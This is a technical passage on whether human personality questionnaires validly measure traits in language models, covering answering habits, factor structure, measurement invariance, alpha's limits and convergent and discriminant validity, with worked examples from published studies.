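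Dropping items also changes what the score covers. If a model skips the items about moods and worries, its average covers a narrower trait than the human norms do. A fairer comparison would rescore the human sample on only the items that the model answered. The researcher can also report the range of scores that the missing answers allow. With 27% of the emotional stability items missing, that range is 1.1 points wide on a five-point scale, which is more than the standard deviation among people.

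Another option is to ask again until the model answers, as O'Malley did. This fills the gaps, but only with answers from the attempts in which the model did not refuse. How often models refuse also depends on the instructions. Shao and colleagues' prompt allowed "N/A", while Contreras asked for answers in a fixed format and got usable ones 99.96% of the time, on a set of questions that included 44 items from a human Big Five questionnaire.

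### Scales that screen respondents

Some questionnaires for people include items whose only purpose is to catch careless or dishonest answers. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) describes how clinicians use them in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false test of personality and mental illness. One group of scales detects inconsistent or uniform answers, another detects exaggerated problems, and a third detects implausibly favorable self-descriptions. Clinicians read these scales first and don't interpret the rest of the profile if the answers fail these checks.

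*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) applied the MMPI to language models with personas. It excluded Falcon-7B Instruct for answering "true" 96% of the time. Models with very inconsistent answers had less reliable scores on the other scales. These results support the claim that the MMPI's screening scales can catch a respondent who ignores the content of the questions. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the MMPI is a valid test of personality traits in language models.

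Scales that detect flattering answers are harder to apply to language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an item from a widely used scale, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can truthfully agree, so a person who agrees with many such items is probably flattering themselves. But a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it might be answering accurately when it agrees.

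Cacioli built six indices for screening language models' reports of confidence rather than personality. Twenty models answered 524 test items and, for each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The indices flag, for example, a model that keeps nearly all its wrong answers or withdraws most of its right ones. They flagged four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose decisions to keep an answer didn't track whether it was right. But an artificial respondent that kept a random 80% of its answers, right or wrong, passed. The method also requires knowing which answers are correct, and a personality questionnaire has no answer key.

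### When a habit can be corrected for

People have answering habits too, and psychologists still use questionnaires, so finding a habit in a model doesn't by itself disqualify its scores. Whether it does depends on how much of the difference between respondents' scores remains after removing the habit. In Meyer and colleagues' data, most of the difference between people remains, but little of the difference between models does.

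A researcher can correct for agree bias if the questionnaire has both true-keyed and reverse-keyed items and the bias adds about the same amount to every answer. With equal numbers of each, averaging the scored items makes the correction, so the 3.3 in the worked case is already corrected. It is above the midpoint of 3 only because the model agreed slightly more with the true-keyed items (4.2) than with the reverse-keyed ones (3.6). If that gap reappears with new items, new wordings and a reversed scale, the content of the items affects the answers, and it makes sense to keep testing for a trait. If the gap disappears or changes sign, agree bias is the better explanation of the score.

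The correction fails near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait level of 4.6 and a habit of 0.9 should answer 5.5 on true-keyed items, but it can't go above 5, so its corrected score is 4.35 instead of 4.6. Meyer and colleagues also found that reversing the answer scale on every item wasn't enough to separate habit from trait. They suggest reversing it on only half the items, which nobody has yet tested.

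Flattery is harder to remove, because it pushes every answer in the same direction as a desirable trait would, and Meyer and colleagues' formulas count it as part of the trait. O'Malley's results suggest that it doesn't raise every model's score equally, so it could also change how models rank. The size of the shift depended on the model and the questionnaire, and in one case its direction did too. Pairing equally desirable statements reduces the problem. But a flattering answer can also be true, if the developer has trained the model to be as considerate as it claims. Checking this requires evidence of how the model treats people.

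## Testing whether the items vary together as they do in people

People who agree with "Is talkative" usually disagree with "Tends to be quiet", and neither answer is closely related to how tidy they are. Psychologists treat this pattern as evidence that a single trait underlies the extraversion items. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models' answers before observing any behaviour outside the questionnaire.

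### Factor analysis on four items

The table below gives invented correlations between four extraversion items for a group of people and a group of language models. The scorer has already flipped the answers to the two reverse-keyed items, marked R.

| Pair of items | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing, talkative | .56 | .70 |
| Outgoing, quiet (R) | .48 | .28 |
| Outgoing, shy (R) | .40 | .28 |
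| Talkative, quiet (R) | .42 | .28 |
| Talkative, shy (R) | .35 | .28 |
| Quiet (R), shy (R) | .30 | .70 |

If the items have nothing in common except one trait, the measurement equation implies that the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$ (with answers and trait rescaled to a standard deviation of 1). Loadings of .8 for "outgoing", .7 for "talkative", .6 for "quiet" and .5 for "shy" reproduce all six of the people's correlations. For example, "outgoing" and "talkative" should correlate at .8 × .7, or .56, and they do.

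A single factor cannot reproduce the models' correlations, whatever its four loadings. The best-fitting one predicts .42 for every pair of items, which is .28 too low for pairs keyed the same way and .14 too high for pairs keyed in opposite ways. Two correlated factors, one for the true-keyed items and one for the reverse-keyed items, fit exactly. Given these results, a researcher would suspect that the models differ in how readily they agree with statements as well as in extraversion.

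Exploratory factor analysis does the same job for larger questionnaires. It lets every item load on every factor, and the researcher looks at which loadings turn out large. For the BFI-2, the hoped-for result is a block structure, in which the twelve items for each trait load strongly on one factor and weakly on the other four. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher instead fixes in advance the loadings that should be zero in theory, then checks how well the restricted model reproduces the data. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

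$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(N-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the gap between the observed relations among items and those a model implies, $df$ is the model's degrees of freedom, and $N$ is the number of respondents. $M$ stands for the researcher's model and 0 for a model in which the items are unrelated. By a common convention, fit is acceptable if the CFI is at least .95 and the RMSEA is at most .06.

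Good fit means little if the loadings are low, because almost any factor model can reproduce correlations near zero. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, had GPT-3.5 answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as 1,000 personas based on the demographic details of real people. The RMSEA was .06, the same as for 123,828 people. But most of GPT-3.5's loadings were below .50, and an index similar to the CFI was only .57, compared with .75 for people. Researchers should therefore report loadings as well as fit.

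### Measurement invariance

Even if two groups' answers form the same factors, their scores may not be comparable. The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993, which Sühr and colleagues write as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every trait level $y$ and every group $g$, where $F$ is the distribution of answers. In other words, once a researcher knows a respondent's trait level, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a language model adds nothing to a prediction of the answers.

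Researchers test this in steps. At each step, they require more parts of the measurement equation to be the same in both groups and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

| Step | What must be the same | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other variables in each group |
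| Scalar | The baselines (intercepts) as well | The groups' average trait levels |
| Strict | The noise in each item as well | The spread of the observed scores |

In an earlier example, "Is talkative" had a baseline of 3.3 and a loading of 0.8 in people. If its loading in models were only 0.2, a model one unit above average on the trait would answer 3.5, which corresponds to only a quarter of a unit above average in the human equation. If the loading were the same but the baseline in models were 4.1, a model with an average trait level would look one unit more extraverted than the average person. A study that compares models' averages with human norms therefore needs scalar invariance, even if it concludes only that the averages are similar.

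A common rule for the later steps is that the CFI should fall by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rise by no more than .015. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applied this rule to people of different genders and nationalities. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the steps on simulated men and women whose answers came from a language model. The CFI was .954 with the same pattern, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal baselines. The drop of .021 at the last step exceeds the rule's limit, which is a reason not to compare the two groups' averages. Passing every step would still not have justified comparing models with people, because both groups were simulated.

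The factor model has to fit each group separately before the steps make sense. Some researchers apply the same condition when comparing countries. For example, in one of its two analyses, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) kept only the countries whose own data fitted the model. Comparisons between people and language models have often failed to meet this condition.

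Sühr and colleagues give the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" as an example of unequal loadings. It loaded .60 on openness among Soto and John's students and .25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so openness explained about 36% of the variation in the students' answers and 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run to 18 of the 60 items, so the analysis used the other 42. With 42 unrelated items and 100 runs, chance would produce loadings of around .2. GPT-4's answers to this item may therefore have varied at random from run to run, which could happen whether or not GPT-4 has a stable level of openness.

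### Why high internal consistency is not enough

Many studies report Cronbach's alpha instead of a factor analysis. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ and equal variances, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The formula for alpha uses only the average of the correlations between items, so alpha can't show which items correlate strongly and which weakly. In the four-item example, alpha is .74 for both the people and the models, although a single factor explains the people's answers but not the models'.

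Longer questionnaires make the problem worse. If twelve items form two clusters of six, with correlations of .8 within each cluster and .2 between them, the average correlation is .47 and alpha is .915, which most researchers would call excellent. Yet only 39% of the variance in the sum-score comes from what all twelve items share, while 58% comes from the two clusters separately and 3% from noise. If the clusters were unrelated, alpha would still be .87, almost the same as the .88 that Soto and John found for extraversion.

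An answering habit can also raise alpha. If a habit of agreeing accounts for half the variance of each answer and the rest is noise, twelve true-keyed items have an alpha of .92 even though they measure no trait. Reverse-keying half of them would push alpha below zero. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 personality and risk-taking scales and tasks, which ranged from entirely one-directional to fully balanced. The balance of an instrument's items almost entirely predicted how reliable it appeared for language models. They could also change a model's profile by choosing different items.

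### Three models and the BFI-2

Sühr and colleagues' 2023 persona experiment shows how far alpha and structure can diverge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each completed the BFI-2 questionnaire 100 times in each of three settings: personas with separate prompts, personas in one conversation, and a fixed first answer without personas. Each persona was a few short statements, for example that the person was a vegan and practised yoga.

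The exploratory analysis found the five expected blocks in people but in none of the models, whatever the setting. GPT-4's loadings somewhat separated true-keyed from reverse-keyed items. Llama 2's answers fell into two components when the first answer was fixed.

Sühr and colleagues then tried several confirmatory models. The table shows the results for personas when all the items were given in one conversation. Alpha and the first two pairs of fit indices are averages over the five traits.

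| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait: CFI, RMSEA | Three facets per trait: CFI, RMSEA | All five traits together: CFI, RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49, .65 | .61, .58 | .32, .39 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74, .10 | .39, .15 | .36, .10 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78, .13 | .55, .25 | .58, .12 |
| People | .87 | .79, .13 | .90, .09 | .71, .07 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. With a fixed first answer and no personas, its alpha reached .96, while the CFI for a model with one factor per trait fell to .39. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability when the factor model behind it does not fit the data.

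With one factor per trait, the factor model fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, and fitted neither well. In the column for three facets, the fit improves to .90 for people but drops to .55 for GPT-4. However, for the language models, Sühr and colleagues assumed that a trait's three facets were uncorrelated, which lowers the fit for any respondents whose sociability and energy rise together. The human figures come from Soto and John, and such a large improvement would be surprising under the same restriction, so the figures in this column may not be comparable.

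The human figures in the last column are for a different questionnaire with 50 items. Also, 100 respondents is a small sample for a 60-item factor model, and a small sample can make even a correct factor model appear to fit badly. The missing blocks are better evidence than any single index that these language models' personas didn't differ along the five human dimensions. Since no language model's answers fitted acceptably, Sühr and colleagues could not test whether the loadings and baselines were equal.

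### How GPT-3.5 came to look sadistic

Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people and compared their answers with those from 399 usable runs of GPT-3.5, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo. The questionnaires were the 60-item HEXACO and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", rated from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me).

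The expected six-factor HEXACO model fitted people's answers only moderately (CFI .75, RMSEA .07). For GPT-3.5, the software estimated correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. In an exploratory analysis of people's answers, the items mostly grouped as the theory predicts, with one extra factor. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Peereboom and colleagues checked whether varying the temperature had caused these results by collecting 401 new runs at each of ten fixed temperatures, but still found no sensible structure.

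They also worked out what they would have concluded from the scores alone. The table shows average scores on the four dark traits and each trait's correlation with honesty-humility, a HEXACO trait that is close to their opposite.

| Dark trait | Average: people | Average: GPT-3.5 | Correlation: people | Correlation: GPT-3.5 | Correlation: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 1.92 | 1.68 | −.57 | .41 | −.24 |
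| Grandiose entitlement | 1.70 | 1.69 | −.50 | .41 | −.22 |
| Sadistic cruelty | 1.15 | 1.68 | −.33 | .40 | −.22 |
| Entitlement rage | 1.68 | 1.70 | −.37 | .41 | −.23 |

Peereboom and colleagues reject two conclusions that a researcher might draw from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores, because neither model's answers had the structure that would make the scores meaningful. The first is that GPT-3.5 is sadistic and unsafe, which a researcher comparing averages might conclude because it scored well above people on sadistic cruelty. The second is that the questionnaires are valid for GPT-4, which might seem to follow because it scored lower than people on all four traits and each trait correlated negatively with honesty-humility, as in people.

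GPT-3.5's scores may have a simpler explanation. Its four averages are almost identical, as are its four correlations, and each average has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If one run in seven answered "very much like me" to all 42 statements and the others answered "not at all like me", every trait would have an average and a standard deviation of about 1.7. GPT-3.5 would then look sadistic only because people score so low on cruelty, since the same 1.7 is below their average for psychopathy.

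GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items both failed a standard check of whether items share enough variance for factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues took this to mean that no latent factor was present. But some items were almost perfectly predictable from the others, so the answers may have failed the check because the items were near-copies of one another. In that case the answers had a common cause, though probably not a dark personality.

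### Structure in newer models

These models are long out of date, but some of the same problems persist. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) could not calculate all the correlations between Big Five traits for OpenAI, Claude and Gemma models, because some trait scores never varied. When models are given personas, their answers usually vary enough, and alpha looks acceptable. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found average alphas of .79 to .86 across 11 models, in line with human values. When the variation came from model settings instead of personas, one model, GPT-4o mini, had alphas of about zero.

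Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė audited 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by having each answer as 100 of the Lithuanian employees. Alpha was higher for the models than for people in 79% of model-subscale combinations, by a median of .05. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. For the median model, an item's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value for work performance and 0.47 times for work engagement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the reduced variance inflates alpha.

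Shrinking every answer towards the midpoint by the same proportion leaves the correlations, and so alpha, unchanged. Shrinkage raises alpha only when the variation specific to each item shrinks more than the variation the items share. For example, twelve items that correlate at .40 have an alpha of .89. Halving each item's unshared variance raises alpha to .94, although the answers contain no more information about the trait.

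Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found evidence of this kind of shrinkage. They gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The descriptions accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. Most of the variation among people with the same description was missing from the models' answers, and running the models again restored only 12% of it. The models' answers also varied along fewer independent dimensions. The effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if all the questions were unrelated, was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model.

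Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the factors themselves, using Tucker's congruence coefficient. For an item's loadings $a_i$ in people and $b_i$ in a model, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2}}$$

and it equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. High values can arise by chance, because the software looks for the best match between factors and because items that all load positively look alike in any order. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the item labels in each model's results 500 times and recalculated the coefficient.

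| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |

On work performance, seven models had no usable factor solution, and the rest reproduced the human factors far better than chance. Congruence was slightly higher on work engagement, but ten models did no better than chance. On average, the models' answers failed a standard test of whether two subscales measure different things for 67% of pairs, compared with 33% for people's answers.

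These results are about personas, so they show which differences between people a model can portray. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) instead treated each of 50 models as one respondent. They gave the models 45 questionnaires without personas. For each questionnaire, they scored the models on the main dimension along which they differed, then analysed the 45 sets of scores together. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. The first component spanned questionnaires on personality, empathy, mindfulness and emotion.

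Models at one end of this component more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Plisiecki and colleagues stress that endorsing such statements doesn't show that a model has the experiences. This interpretation also only partly explains the component, because ratings of the items' content explained just 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to it. The 47.1% can't be compared directly with a human figure, because people did not answer the same 45 questionnaires. But the study gives reason to doubt that a gap between two models' scores on a questionnaire reflects a difference in the trait named in its title.

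The format of the questions may matter too. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a method that assesses models' values from their free-form writing. The method largely recovered the circular arrangement of values that psychologists expect, which rating scales had failed to produce.

### What a human-like structure would show

A model that reproduced all five factors would pass a test that constant and random answers fail. But the five-factor structure could come from the meaning of the items. *semanticfa* (2026) reports that when a language model predicted correlations from wording, its predictions correlated .59 with the observed values for pairs of items and .84 with those for pairs of scales. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) found that a language model's associations between personality words had a structure very similar to that of people's ratings.

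A language model could therefore give similar answers to "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable" because it has learned that the words go together, even if it has no underlying trait that produces the answers.

### What a missing structure counts against

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) notes that human data, especially from different populations, also often fit factor models poorly and fail invariance tests. It calls applying confirmatory factor analysis to models' answers "both trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of the models' capability.

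The figures above support the first part of this argument, since no human CFI in either experiment reached .95. A model's failure to reach it therefore proves little on its own, and researchers should run the same analysis on people and models, with similar sample sizes, and compare the results. In both experiments, the items still grouped largely as expected in the human data but not in the models' data. A model's poor fit also still matters when the human fit is poor. If invariance fails between two countries, psychologists have reason to doubt a comparison of their averages, and the same applies to people and models.

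A more serious objection is that a model with a stable trait would show no structure across its runs, because they would differ only through noise. Peereboom and colleagues reply that even if a model is more like one individual, honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with the dark traits. But that correlation also describes differences between people, and one individual's repeated answers needn't show it. So neither their results nor the missing structure in any one model's runs refutes a trait. Those runs also provide no evidence that the items measure the trait, so the objection doesn't justify treating the sum-scores as measures of it.

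Studies that use many models as respondents, such as those by Plisiecki et al. and Meyer et al., avoid this problem. So far they have not found the human pattern, but a sample with more leading models and fewer related ones could give a different result.

Finally, models could have traits that people lack. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety might be meaningless for a language model, and that some dimension that matters for models might have no human counterpart. Failing to find the Big Five in models doesn't count against such a trait, and Contreras found five other factors across 25 models, though the overall fit was poor. A researcher who proposes such a trait still has to show that its items vary together, and that the pattern reappears in models that weren't used to choose the items. Human norms wouldn't help interpret the scores, because people would not be a reference group for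 that trait.

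## Testing whether the score separates one trait from another

Even if a model's answers to the agreeableness items vary together, the score might reflect something else, such as a habit of giving flattering answers. To find out, a researcher needs to check whether the score agrees with a different measure of agreeableness (convergent validity) and correlates much less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

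Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test can fail because its correlations with other tests are too high, not just because they are too low. If an agreeableness score correlates .80 with another agreeableness test and .80 with a test of tidiness, it doesn't measure agreeableness in particular.

### The table of traits and methods

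Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire score for agreeableness depends partly on agreeableness and partly on how the respondent uses rating scales, which would affect a questionnaire on any trait. To separate these influences, the researcher measures each of several traits by each of several methods and tabulates all the correlations in what Campbell and Fiske call a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

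Suppose a researcher tests 60 unrelated models for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each model completes a questionnaire and replies to a set of ordinary requests, and people rate how considerate and how thorough the replies are. Each model then has four scores, which give six correlations across the models. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Pair of scores | Two real traits | One shared habit |
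|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness: questionnaire and text | .49 | .49 |
| Conscientiousness: questionnaire and text | .49 | .49 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness, both by questionnaire | .26 | .49 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness, both from text | .26 | .49 |
| Agreeableness by questionnaire, conscientiousness from text | .10 | .49 |
| Conscientiousness by questionnaire, agreeableness from text | .10 | .49 |

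In the middle column, each score has a loading of .7 on its trait and .4 on its method, and the two traits correlate at .20. Two measures of the same trait using different methods therefore correlate at .7 × .7, or .49. Measures of different traits using different methods correlate at .49 × .20, or about .10. Sharing a method adds .4 × .4, or .16, which raises the correlation between different traits to about .26.

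In the right-hand column, neither trait affects any of the scores. All four have a loading of .7 on a habit of making a good impression. This habit leads a model to choose flattering answers and to write in a warm, polished style that raters mistake for both consideration and thoroughness. A researcher who measured only agreeableness would find a correlation of .49 in both cases and could not tell the two cases apart.

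Campbell and Fiske first require that measures of the same trait correlate well above zero, and in both columns they do. Second, these correlations must be higher than those between scores that share neither trait nor method. Only the middle column meets this requirement (.49 against .10), since the right-hand column shows no difference. A third, stricter requirement is that two measures of one trait agree more than measures of different traits by the same method. Only the middle column meets this one too (.49 against .26). Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern across methods. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits form only one pair.

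Tests for people often fail these requirements. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and took a word-association test of the same traits. The children's judgments of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, while scores for the same trait from the two methods correlated only between .10 and .16. Someone with only the judgments might have concluded that courteous children are usually honest, but the judgments may mostly have reflected how much the children liked one another.

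*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* updates the procedure by comparing correlations between latent factors instead of sum-scores. This removes the effect of random error but requires a measurement model that fits the data, and such models have mostly not fit language models' answers to human questionnaires.

### Why two measures that agree may share an error

Methods can be more or less independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske place reliability (agreement between nearly identical methods) and validity (agreement between very different methods) at opposite ends of one continuum. Two questionnaires that both use rating scales are similar methods, so the same answering habit can affect scores on both.

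The measurement equation that Meyer and colleagues used can show how large the effect might be. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, a respondent with trait level $\theta$ and answering habit $b$ has an average score of

$$S = \theta + (1-2p)\,b$$

plus noise. Consider two questionnaires on unrelated traits, each with 30% of its items reverse-keyed. If the habit accounts for 85% of the variation between respondents, roughly what Meyer and colleagues found for models, the two scores will correlate at about .48, leaving noise aside. If it accounts for 12%, a typical figure for people, they will correlate at .02. The same pair of questionnaires could therefore look separate in people and closely related in models.

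This calculation assumes that a respondent has the same habit on both questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's habit was fairly stable in direction and size, and more stable across questionnaires than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Balanced keying ($p$ = .5) removes the effect of this habit, but not the effect of flattering answers, which can also raise several scores at once.

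Even methods that look quite different can share an error. Contreras compared 25 models' questionnaire scores with ratings of text those models had written. Three language models rated the text, and 151 people rated a subset of it. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, questionnaire scores correlated .53 with the three models' ratings but only .18 with people's. The two sets of ratings correlated .59 with each other.

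If responsiveness were the only thing linking the three measures, the correlation between questionnaire scores and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or .31. The observed .18 suggests that the questionnaire and the language-model judges share something that people's ratings lack. Contreras ruled out length and formatting as the explanation, but 25 models are too few to exclude a single common cause. A researcher who had relied on language models as judges would have reported good convergent validity and missed the problem.

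### The strongest positive result

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of this kind that favours the questionnaires. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales for related subjects such as aggression and creativity. The models, all now long out of date, came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

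Serapio-García and colleagues used persona prompts to vary the model's answers. Each prompt began with one of 50 short biographical descriptions, such as one of a person who keeps a saltwater aquarium and is allergic to peanuts. They combined these with five wordings of the instructions and five versions of the answer scale, which made 1,250 profiles. They presented each item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. Each profile answered both questionnaires, so they could correlate the two sets of scores across profiles.

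They required scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires to correlate at least .60 on average. They also required that correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by an average of at least .40. The table gives the averages for ten of the models.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average gap | Met both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 | Yes |
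| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .39 | .48 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | .41 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | .40 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 | .43 | Borderline |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 | Borderline |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .54 | .29 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 | No |
| Llama 2 70B | .00 | .03 | −.02 | No |

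The two borderline models pass on these figures, but the paper's summary of results lists their gaps as .38 and .39, just below the threshold. The other eight models failed. Six of the 18 were base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and their same-trait correlations were all between −.01 and .05. Among the models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better.

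GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the second threshold matters. Its same-trait correlation was high, at .84, but a character's extraversion score on one questionnaire also predicted its scores for other traits on the second questionnaire fairly well.

Even for the models that passed, scores on different traits overlapped considerably. If one general dimension caused all of GPT-4o's correlations between different traits, it would account for .42/.90, or 47%, of what the two questionnaires had in common. The characters may have differed partly in how pleasant they were overall.

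Besides covering the same trait, both questionnaires used rating scales, and each profile kept the same instructions and answer options throughout. If one version of the scale made a model agree more readily, that version could have raised or lowered scores on both questionnaires. The 1,250 profiles are also not independent respondents, because each description appears in 25 of them. Serapio-García and colleagues give this as one reason for not relying on factor analysis.

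They also recognised that two questionnaires might agree because they share a method, so they compared questionnaire scores with software's ratings of social media posts by the same characters. The average correlation was .67, compared with .38 in people, but the prompts for this test specified the character's trait level.

### A model's own trait or its skill at playing characters

Each correlation in the table comes from one model answering in the role of many different characters. Adding a point to every agreeableness score from GPT-4o would not change any of its correlations, so they don't measure how agreeable GPT-4o is when it answers without a persona, or how it differs from other models.

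They do provide evidence of a skill. The descriptions mostly concerned hobbies, food and family, so a model had to infer what sort of person each might describe and portray that person similarly on two questionnaires with different wording. For a company that gives its chatbot a persona, this is useful evidence that the choice of questionnaire won't greatly change the persona's profile. The base models' failure fits this interpretation. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language also help models emulate personality.

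The researchers' wording fits a claim about characters. They call the traits "synthetic", and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes how models "mimic personality depending on the user". The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o has a separate level of each of the Big Five, so the result doesn't prove that it does.

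In *Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yibai Li, Xiaolin Lin and colleagues asked four models whether Amazon's product recommendations were useful and easy to use, and whether they intended to buy from Amazon again. To create variation, they gave a random answer to a random first question and had the model answer the rest in light of the answers so far. They report that the answers generally met standard criteria for convergent and discriminant validity, except that LLaMA-2 failed on convergent validity. Although none of these models shops on Amazon, their answers can separate usefulness from ease of use because the models continue a survey coherently, which is why the researchers describe the result as psychological reasoning.

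### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Evidence about models' own traits has to come from comparing models with one another. In *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025) treated 88 small models as individual participants. They turned questionnaires into pairs of sentences and had each model estimate whether the second sentence followed from the first. They report that, much as in people, anxiety and depression rose together and fell as sense of coherence (finding life understandable, manageable and meaningful) rose.

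The same pattern would appear if the models differed only in how negatively they complete sentences. To check whether negative tone alone changed the scores, Reuben and colleagues trained models on text that was hateful but not depressive. That is a sensible control, but all three scores still came from one method. More than half of the models also shared one architecture, BERT base, so there were probably far fewer than 88 independent respondents.

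Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, covering many more topics. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. If the scores were unrelated, it would account for only about 8% by chance. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the component above .5, ignoring sign. The correlations were .95 for a questionnaire on empathy, .94 for one on mindfulness, .93 for the HEXACO personality questionnaire and .91 for a scale designed to detect socially desirable answers.

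Models from the same developer can score far apart on the general dimension, so it doesn't simply separate one developer's models from another's. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54.

To find out what the general dimension reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues repeated the questionnaires with an instruction to answer as a typical human. If models differ in how readily they claim experiences, this instruction should make their answers more similar, because describing someone else's inner life doesn't require claiming one. For each item, they divided the variance between models without the instruction by the variance with it. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios, but so did items about persistence and appearance. A score that gave more weight to items with high ratios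 correlated .86 with the general dimension, but some correlation was to be expected because both scores came from the same answers.

Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items on six properties. The researchers could match 289 of these items to the models' answers. With the other properties held constant, agreement with items about inner life was associated with a higher position on the dimension (standardized coefficient .23), and agreement with socially desirable items was associated with a lower one (−.41). The other four properties, including whether an item's tone was positive or negative, had no clear effect. The dimension therefore seems to reflect both willingness to claim inner experience and socially desirable answering.

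The six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the dimension. The study didn't estimate how much of the difference between models they explain. Some of the remaining 77.9% will be noise, and some may come from influences the students didn't rate. One of these could be a general habit of agreeing, since none of the six ratings recorded whether an item was reverse-keyed.

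### General variance in people

People's scores on different traits also share general variance. Campbell and Fiske cite a finding from 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person affects the ratings of separate qualities. The traits themselves can also be related, and the Big Five correlate weakly even in good questionnaires.

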